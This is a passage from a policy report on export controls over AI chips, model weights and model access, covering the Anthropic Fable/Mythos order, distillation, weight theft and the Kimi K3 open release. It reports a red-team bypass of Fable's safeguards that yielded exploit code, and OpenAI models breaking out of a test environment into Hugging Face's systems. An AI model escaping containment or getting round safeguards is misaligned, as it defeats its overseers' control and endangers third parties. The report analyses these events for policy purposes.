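Location checks might have shown whether the Megaspeed servers left Malaysia, which Singapore's police could not determine. They would not have detected Alibaba's use of the servers that stayed, because a server rented to a Chinese company is still where its owner said it would be.

### American rules and local willingness

Most of the known events in the Megaspeed case depended on American rules. The United States did not require a licence for sales to Singapore or Malaysia, accepted a paper headquarters unless someone investigated it, let a Chinese-linked supplier buy chips in California and did not restrict rentals. Singapore could hardly have interdicted the servers on its own, because it had no offence to charge until the buyers' lies came to light. The United States was also slow to use the powers it had. It blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after American officials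 had visited the company, by which time Megaspeed's subsidiary had placed its largest recorded order.

Host states' willingness to act matters more after the first sale, when a server is in a Malaysian warehouse and a truck is due to take it to the airport. Singapore was willing to raid, arrest and prosecute on its own initiative, but only under its own fraud law. Malaysia was willing to control American chips directly by requiring permits, though the requirement is little evidence of how often officers enforce it. The Megaspeed record shows that Singapore asked for American help and got little, and it contains no instance of either government refusing an American request to stop a shipment.

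The November rule has American officials decide before the chips leave, when they need no one else's consent. It covers five countries, so a dealer who used to set up companies in Malaysia can set up the next one in a country that isn't listed, and the Commerce Department will then have to notice and add that country.

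## United States controls on model weights and model access

The United States has also twice tried to control AI models rather than the chips that run them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on model weights, but abandoned it before anyone had to comply. In June 2026 it ordered one company to keep foreigners from using two models, and within hours the company switched both models off worldwide.

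### A licence for closed weights

The outgoing Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, announced on 13 January 2025, put model weights on the American export control list for the first time. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the new entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send them anywhere in the world.

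The Bureau of Industry and Security used the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's performance and set the threshold at 10^26. One H200 would need about 3,200 years to do that many operations on 16-bit numbers. About 13,000 H200s running at full speed could do them in three months, though real training runs are less efficient. The threshold was roughly double what developers had used for the most advanced models of the time, so the entry covered no existing model.

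Open-weight models of any size were exempt, and so were closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. If a Chinese company had published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, American developers could have exported the weights of any closed model trained with fewer operations than that without a licence. The second exemption was reasonable, since there is little point in controlling a model's weights when anyone can download an equally good model, but it meant that foreign developers could loosen an American control by publishing their models.

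A company could also download an open model, train it further and keep the result private. It would then need a licence only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher.

### Three groups of countries

The framework sorted countries into three groups. The first contained the United States and eighteen partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, but only ten of the European Union's 27 members. The third contained Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. All other countries were in the second group, including India, Singapore, and Poland and Portugal, which had helped to write the rules of the Proliferation Security Initiative.

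Each country in the middle group could import up to about 50,000 H200s or their equivalent, and twice as many if its government gave Washington certain assurances. For weights, the middle group had hardly any advantage over the third. Companies with headquarters in the first group could receive controlled weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met the bureau's security standards and was not in a third-group country. Everyone else needed a licence, and the bureau would review their applications with a presumption of denial.

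At full speed, 50,000 H200s can do 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks, so a middle-group country could have trained a controlled model itself. The bureau therefore claimed authority over closed weights trained abroad on controlled American chips. A Polish company that trained such a model in Warsaw would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in India, and would probably not have got one. Companies in partner countries that bought chips without a licence also had to promise not to rent customers outside the first group enough computing power to train a controlled model.

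It is hard to see how the bureau would have enforced the control on weights. Customs officers in Warsaw would have had no physical shipment to inspect, and American officials would have had to learn of the transfer from someone who knew about it. The storage security standards were probably more useful, because they would have made theft harder. But they were a condition for sending weights abroad, and thieves can also copy weights from a server in the United States.

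The middle group included American allies, some of which objected to their placement, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". No exporter ever had to apply for a licence for weights, so there is no evidence of how the control would have worked.

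### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the general public, with safeguards that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

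It was an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a company now needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters take effect without a draft rule or public comment, and the government does not publish them. The Commerce Department had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The bureau can therefore issue the letters quickly, but no other department has to check its reasoning.

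Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign person, anywhere. That category includes people who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents of the United States, so it covered some of Anthropic's employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

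Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. A provider can estimate which country a request comes from, but not whether a user in Chicago is Canadian. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

### What the government feared

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

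The seriousness of the bypass is disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

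Anthropic is probably right about the particular bypass. It was defending its product, but its claims were specific, and the government has not published the evidence for its own claims. Officials still had some reason to worry that a small hole in the safeguards might lead to a larger one, because Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

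Some observers suspected that the order was further punishment in a political dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in February. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Anthropic was therefore not the only company under pressure, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

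### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable remained subject to export controls. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

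On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models before release. A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with officials to restore it to other partners in the United States and abroad.

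A June executive order had asked developers to voluntarily share new models with the government before releasing them. When a congressman asked Kessler how he could make the next company do so, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". The bureau's 18-day order may therefore continue to affect how American companies release models.

### Whether remote use is an export

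The main legal objection is that Anthropic had not exported anything. The bureau had long held that remote use of cloud software is not in itself an export. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), three opinions to that effect were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

For foreigners inside the United States, the government relies on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not a release, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The bureau decided in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

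The government could reply that access amounts to release because users can extract a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. But the deemed-export rule does not cover the compiled form of ordinary programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The government could also reply that dangerous answers are themselves controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking tools. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) considers this second reply arguable. It might justify blocking those answers, but Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not identify any controlled item that they would help to make.

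The order's scope was another weakness. One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order also applied to Canadians and Japanese. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, but does not settle whether remote use is an export.

The objection seems strong for ordinary users and weak for foreign employees who handle the weights directly. The *Harvard Law Review* and Rozenshtein both treat the weights as the clearest case of controlled technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that its members doubted the bureau already had authority over remote use.

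### Distillation

Neither control does much to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for a model made by Alibaba. Reuters found the paper describing this work among more than 300 Chinese documents it reviewed, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

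Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, whose weights never leave the developer's servers, so the 2025 framework would not have applied. The June order did restrict use, but only of two models and for 18 days. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their outputs to build competing models, but a company in another country may ignore them.

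On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) in millions of exchanges. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarise the allegations.

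| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models | Its V3 and R1 models |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and others | Its Kimi K2 and K3 models |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agent tasks in its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | Its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agent tasks in its Step 4 model |
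| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

Outsiders cannot check most of these detailed claims without the American companies' usage logs. The documents Reuters reviewed support part of the case. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. That confirms the practice, but not the scale or the fraudulent accounts that the agencies allege.

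If the claim about Moonshot is true, the company had little time to distill Fable 5. The model was public for three days in June and about two weeks in July before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. This is possible, since developers often use distilled data late in training, and the agencies say that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. Most of the models they say DeepSeek distilled, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after the original V3 of December 2024 and could have contributed only to later versions. The criticism of the original figure therefore depends on the older GPT-4 models.

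The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence that the state directed them.

### China's reply and the providers' defences

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It described distillation as a neutral, common technique and said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

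It is also unclear how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers dependent on whoever makes the next breakthrough.

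The company that runs the stronger model is best placed to stop distillation, because every question passes through its servers. It can look for accounts that send thousands or millions of questions on one topic, or that reach their usage limit as soon as they open. But a bank or a research group testing models may behave similarly. The agencies suggest that companies quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect, so some innocent customers would unknowingly pay for worse answers. Closing an account does not recover the answers its owner has already saved.

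Allied governments could help by telling one another which resellers and accounts the distillers use, much as participants in the Proliferation Security Initiative exchange information about suspect cargoes. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called for sharing information with allied nations. According to SecureWorld, the agencies did not specify who would organise the sharing between companies or what legal protection participants would have.

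### What allies lost

The United States cut off access to Fable and Mythos by sending one letter to one company under its jurisdiction, without having to find a ship, persuade a port state or share intelligence with a partner. Users had no copies of the weights, so they lost the models for as long as the order lasted. A producing state can therefore cut off access to closed models on its own and within hours, while an informal coalition can rarely cut off access to chips.

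Allies had no say in the June order and were not exempt from it. The 2025 framework had favoured eighteen partners, but the June order applied equally to a hospital in London and a military laboratory in Beijing. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, and organisations could no longer use them to find weaknesses in their own software. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order, which was meant to stop attackers, hurt defenders.

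IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* cautions against treating the export control as a weapon aimed at Europe, because American users lost access too. It suggests that the restriction probably reached so widely because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. This account of the motive seems right, but it does little to reassure customers abroad. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

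Woodward and Rogoyski compare US control over access to AI models with its control over GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Few countries could afford to do the same with leading AI models, whose training costs multiply by 2 to 3.5 every year. A cheaper protection is to run open-weight models on domestic servers, where no foreign government can switch them off, although many of the best ones come from China.

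## Copied weights, the release of Kimi K3 and server seizures

A government that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has its own copy of the weights, so a letter from the US government would not cut off its access. For the same reason, no government can be sure of taking a model away from someone who already has it.

### How long a copy takes

In July 2026 Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). If each parameter took up one byte, the file would be 2.8 terabytes. A data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer it in about 37 minutes, and a decent home connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 62 hours.

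The real file is smaller. The software developer Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the download is 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter. That cuts the copying time to 21 minutes on the faster line and 35 hours on the slower one. Real connections rarely run at full speed, but even at a tenth of it the faster line would finish in an afternoon, while the customs officers in the hypothetical port had two days to open the crates.

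The weights are so much larger than the answers a developer's servers send to customers that a terabyte leaving in an hour should stand out to defenders. The developer can also cap outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit a second, copying a file the size of Kimi K3 would take about 144 days. But only the developer can do this, and only while the weights are still on its own machines.

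### Why one leak is enough

Suppose thieves make 20 independent attempts to copy a model, and the defenders have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one. The defenders then have about a 36 per cent chance (0.95^20) of stopping all 20, so the thieves will probably get the model. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the defenders would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of stopping each attempt.

If smugglers send 20 consignments of 1,000 H200 chips at the same odds, the chance that at least one gets through is again 64 per cent, but on average they obtain 1,000 of the 20,000 chips. Those 1,000 chips would need more than three years to do 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American framework of January 2025. A 5 per cent leak that does little harm to chip controls can therefore completely defeat controls on weights.

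Real attempts are not independent. If all 20 relied on the same weakness, the defenders would stop either all of them or none, and their chance of stopping all 20 would be back at 95 per cent. But thieves usually try different methods, and they have no time limit.

In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week someone leaked them online, where anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing the weights and building on them.

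Anyone who copies a model still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3's weights would fill the memory of at least 12 H200s, so running it would take two ordinary eight-chip servers. These would cost about $480,000 at the price Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary agreed to pay, which many companies and some criminal groups could afford. Serving thousands of customers at once would take far more chips, so chip controls can limit how much someone does with a copied model even when the controls cannot stop that person from getting it.

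### Where governments can stop a copy

The developer's own servers are the best place to stop weights from being copied, because they hold every copy until someone breaks in. The company controls them, and its government can regulate them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them from unauthorised access, release or theft. A code of practice asks for access controls, encryption, simulated attacks and protection against insiders. It also covers self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of the provider's control. But the Act's duty concerns unauthorised copying, so it does not stop a developer from publishing its weights.

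Many files then go to a host, a company that stores them and lets others download or use them. The best-known host for open models is the American company Hugging Face. The government of the host's country can order the host to remove a file, which stops further downloads from that site but doesn't affect copies already downloaded. Hosts also have to keep intruders out. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment the company believed was isolated and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who had reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the environment properly.

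Close allies have disagreed about when putting a file on a foreign server counts as an export. *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018), a SIPRI paper, compared national practices in Europe. Germany treated moving controlled software to a server outside the EU as an export. Britain went by where the person opening the file was, so the upload needed no licence, but giving someone abroad access did. The Netherlands did the same, but only if the server was secure. A coalition of the three would have to agree on when a transfer takes place before it could agree to stop one.

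The last place is the data centre that receives the copy. Its operator and the local government control it, and if it is in the buyer's own country, a foreign coalition has no access. If it is in a friendly third country, officials there could shut the model down, but someone would first have to tell them about it, because from the outside a server running a stolen model looks like any other. Location checks on chips would not help, since they show only where a chip is, not which model it is running.

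Between these places, the file crosses networks whose operators can see how much data is passing, but not what the data contains if the sender has encrypted it. There is no equivalent of the port at Taranto, where inspectors could open the BBC China's containers and recognise centrifuge parts.

### How well developers protect their weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because thieves copy the weights and leave the originals in place, so a theft can go unnoticed. The accusations that American agencies made in September 2026 concerned distillation, which does not require the weights.

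Model weights are an attractive target for theft because a leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, yet its weights fit on a few drives. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protecting weights against the strongest adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. Many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, so someone who had the file could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

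The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers have committed to withstanding organised cybercriminals and dishonest employees, while others have made no public security commitment. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and estimates that some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would take years.

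*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's late 2025 policy, which listed the groups the company meant to keep out. They included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, but state-sponsored programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against thieves with the full resources of a state, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

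Google DeepMind's framework refers to a scale of security levels devised by RAND, an American research organisation. AI Lab Watch, a critical newsletter, objects that the company only recommends these levels and gives no details that would make its plans credible. This criticism seems fair, although publishing defences in detail would also help attackers.

Developers have therefore promised the least protection against the thieves who would most worry an informal coalition. Governments could help by warning companies about particular intruders, since intelligence agencies may notice an operation before its target does. For this purpose, the Proliferation Security Initiative's commitment to share information quickly is more useful than its provisions for boarding ships.

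### How unlawful transfers come to light

States have tried to control transfers of software and technical data for decades, and their experience suggests that they usually learn of a transfer late. Bromley and Maletta explain that an electronic transfer may leave no clear physical trace, which makes it hard to prevent and to prove. Licensing authorities can require a company to record each transfer, but an auditor may not be able to tell whether the company has falsified its records. Dutch customs officials said they could demand strong security for data in the cloud, but it was unclear how they would check compliance. As late as 2019, no EU member state appeared to have prosecuted anyone for an intangible transfer.

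The best-known thefts of nuclear secrets came to light years afterwards. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the first bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and Fuchs confessed the following year. Abdul Qadeer Khan took blueprints for two types of centrifuge from the enrichment company Urenco in the Netherlands before returning to Pakistan in the 1970s. Pakistan already had its enrichment plant when a Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983. An appeal court later overturned the conviction on procedural grounds.

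The parts on the BBC China in 2003 were for a centrifuge descended from those Urenco designs. Officials were still able to intercept the parts nearly thirty years after the blueprints got out.

Outsiders started other investigations. King's College London's *Catalogue of Case Studies on Intangible Technology Transfers* (2020) describes a UN panel of experts' investigation into whether a regional centre for space training in Asia had passed technology to North Korea. Another case concerns British universities that worked with a Chinese aerospace manufacturer linked to Iran's missile programme. In such cases the technology passes through teaching and joint research, so an investigator can at best establish who learned what.

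Late discovery mattered less for blueprints than it would for weights. Bromley and Maletta conclude that software and technical data often have a limited effect unless the recipient also gets practical know-how, and usually equipment as well. Soviet scientists had Fuchs's description of the bomb and still took four years to build one, because they had to work out for themselves much of what the Americans had learned by experiment. In the 1970s the Chinese company Xian Aero-Engine bought the right to assemble a Rolls-Royce jet engine and was offered training, but still failed to learn how to make its own.

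A trained model is different because the expensive part of the work is already in the file. A thief who has the weights does not need to know how the developer chose the data or fixed failed training runs. Running a very large model takes skilled engineers and the right supporting code, but many companies have both. Building the next model would take much more. RAND points out that a developer can keep its weights on a few secured servers, while the ideas behind its training methods are spread through documents, conversations and people's heads. This makes weights easier to guard than know-how.

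### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the full weights by 27 July, so nobody would have to steal them. Until then, people could use the model only through Moonshot's services or under arrangements with the company. Moonshot conceded that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but said it beat every other model in its tests.

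The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking ability during those eleven days. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the promised release.

ExploitBench measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

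In the other test, the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, far less often than the best closed models. That rate could still be useful to an attacker who can retry, although defenders of a real network might notice the failed attempts.

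The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. This matters more for an open-weight model because the developer cannot fix the safeguards in copies that other people already have.

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July (Chang 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). It also published a technical report on how it had trained the model, and some of the software it had used. According to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*, which carried the company's statement, anyone could download the model and build it into a product.

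Under the licence, a company that sells access to AI models and has revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months, counting its affiliates, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Willison found that seven providers were already offering the model on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of the release, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

### What a coalition could have done

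The release of Kimi K3 fully met one of the five conditions for an interdiction, knowledge of the transfer, because Moonshot had publicly announced the model's size and a release date. Governments almost never have such precise information about a shipment.

States had few other ways to stop the release of Kimi K3. Moonshot is a Chinese company, and China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose lists would probably not have covered the weights anyway. The American framework of 2025 had exempted open-weight models. A coalition could have asked Beijing to stop the release, but the timing was bad. The launch came just before a world AI conference in Shanghai at which Xi Jinping was expected to set out China's priorities, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

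The United States had some power over the host, Hugging Face, because it is an American company. An order not to host the file would have needed a legal basis and would have faced the free speech objection that programmers raised when Washington applied export controls to encryption software. Even a lawful order would have achieved little, because Moonshot could have put the file on a Chinese site instead.

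The best opportunity to stop Kimi K3 came before its weights existed. Moonshot said that it did not have ample computing power, and it measured the speed of one of its published tools on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. Chip controls did not prevent the model's release, but they may well have delayed it or made the model less capable. They also gave Moonshot a reason to economise, and the company says that it got about two and a half times as much out of its computing power as with its earlier model, Kimi K2.

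After 27 July, governments could have told cloud companies in their own countries not to offer the model. This would have kept it from people who cannot afford two servers of their own, probably including most amateur hackers, but would have had little effect on a state or a well-funded criminal group. It would also have hurt allies that use open-weight models as a hedge against losing American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this hedge more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

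After an open release, governments can prepare for its effects. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. During the current gap, defenders with access to the best closed models can look for the flaws that attackers will later find with open ones.

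AISI doesn't know whether the gap will keep shrinking, because closed models improved sharply in April 2026 and open ones may not catch up as quickly. The open models were cheaper to run. A full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with the older closed models in the comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it also got less far.

A campaign against Kimi K3 would soon have needed repeating, because by late October Moonshot AI was presenting a successor, also open-weight, in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

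### Police seizures of criminal servers

Police have more experience than export control officials in pursuing things that can be copied. The closest precedents for digital interdiction are police operations against ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and against the malware that helps criminals install it.

LockBit was the most active ransomware group in the world when police moved against it in February 2024. It rented its software to other criminals, called affiliates, and took a share of the ransoms. Britain's National Crime Agency led the operation and took over the group's control panel and the website where it published stolen data. In May 2024 police in Europe and North America began Operation Endgame, a continuing campaign against droppers, which are programs that infect a computer and then install other malware.

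| Operation | What police seized or disabled | States that took part | First known return |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit, February 2024 | 34 servers, the control panel and the leak site; more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts frozen | Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States | A new leak site within five days |
| Endgame, May 2024 | More than 100 servers and 2,000 internet domains | France, Germany and the Netherlands, with Britain, Denmark and the United States | The Bumblebee dropper, by October 2024 |
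| Endgame, May 2025 | About 300 servers and 650 domains | Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States | The DanaBot malware, by November 2025 |

In November 2025 the Endgame partners took down or disrupted more than 1,000 further servers. The growing totals show that police have become better at taking them down, and that others remain after each operation.

LockBit came back quickly because it had backups. Its leader said that police had got in through out-of-date web software and that servers without it were untouched. Police also found files on LockBit's servers from victims who had paid the group to delete their data, which showed that seizing servers does little to establish whether other copies remain.

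The operation hurt LockBit, mostly by damaging its reputation. Police published details about the group on its own website and left a message for affiliates who logged in. In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia identified LockBit's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and imposed sanctions on him. The National Crime Agency said that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent and its active affiliates from 194 to 69. The agency was assessing its own operation, but a decline is plausible because criminals had good reason to avoid a partner whose customer records the police had read. Even so, LockBit released a new version of its software in September 2025. Khoroshev was out of reach because Russia does not extradite its citizens.

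These coalitions also had more legal and institutional support than PSI does. The EU agencies Europol and Eurojust, which have their own staff, coordinated much of the work. Hacking and extortion are crimes in all the participating states, so a judge in any of them could authorise a seizure. States do not similarly agree that publishing model weights is a crime.

A stolen model would be more like LockBit if the thieves rented it out. They would need servers that customers could reach, a way to take payment and a reputation for reliability, and police could attack all of these. Seizing the servers would cut off customers, at least until the thieves restored the weights from a backup. A company or intelligence service that ran the model in its own data centre, only for its own use, would have no customers to frighten away, and foreign police could not reach its servers.

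## Free-riding and the coalition that restricts chip sales to Russia

The states that seized LockBit's servers could not arrest its leader, because Russia would not hand him over. A coalition against chip smuggling would also meet refusals, some from states that would be safer if it succeeded. Such a state benefits from others' restraint while bearing none of the burden, which economists call free-riding. Free-riding threatens the fourth condition for an interdiction, a willing state.

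### Why states leave the work to others

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it. In a large group, each member gets the benefit whether or not it helps, and its own help makes little difference. Large groups therefore act only if someone coerces the members or rewards each one separately for helping. In a small group, a few members may gain enough to act anyway, but they usually stop short of what would be best for everyone.

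Olson also noticed that in small groups the big members tend to pay a disproportionate share of the costs. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explained this with two imaginary countries that pay the same price for defence but value it differently. Suppose Big Atlantis would buy 100 units on its own and Little Atlantis would buy 30. Once they are allies, Little Atlantis already benefits from 100 units, so it has no reason to buy any. The imbalance shrinks if Little Atlantis spends part of what it saves on more defence, but it does not disappear. NATO's figures for 1964 roughly fitted the theory. The United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg spent 1.7 per cent. Portugal was an exception at 7.7 per cent, which Zeckhauser later attributed to its colonies.

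Defence spending adds up across allies, whereas a barrier against smuggling is closer to a weakest-link good, where the least effective member determines the result. In a best-shot good, the single best effort determines it. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people free-ride least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games. This makes sense, because someone who slacks in a weakest-link game lowers their own result too. The finding is encouraging for interdiction only if the weakest state gains enough from the common result to make its contribution worthwhile.

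Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* shows how voluntary cooperation between countries can fail. A disease is eradicated only when every country has eliminated it. The last country pays for its own vaccinations and considers only its own benefit, although every other country benefits too. It also has less to gain than the others had, because their vaccinations have already reduced its risk of infection. The benefits of eradicating smallpox were about 90 times the costs, yet for the first seven years donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Barrett concludes that eradication will sometimes need strong international institutions, which an informal coalition lacks by definition.

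Smuggling makes free-riding worse in one respect. As other states tighten their controls, more of the trade moves to the last state that hasn't, so that state gains more by doing nothing.

### Ten transit states

Suppose smugglers can send chips through any of ten transit states. Nine of them each stop 95 per cent of shipments, and the tenth stops 20 per cent. If smugglers choose routes at random, 12.5 per cent of shipments get through on average. If they learn which route is weak and all use it, 80 per cent get through.

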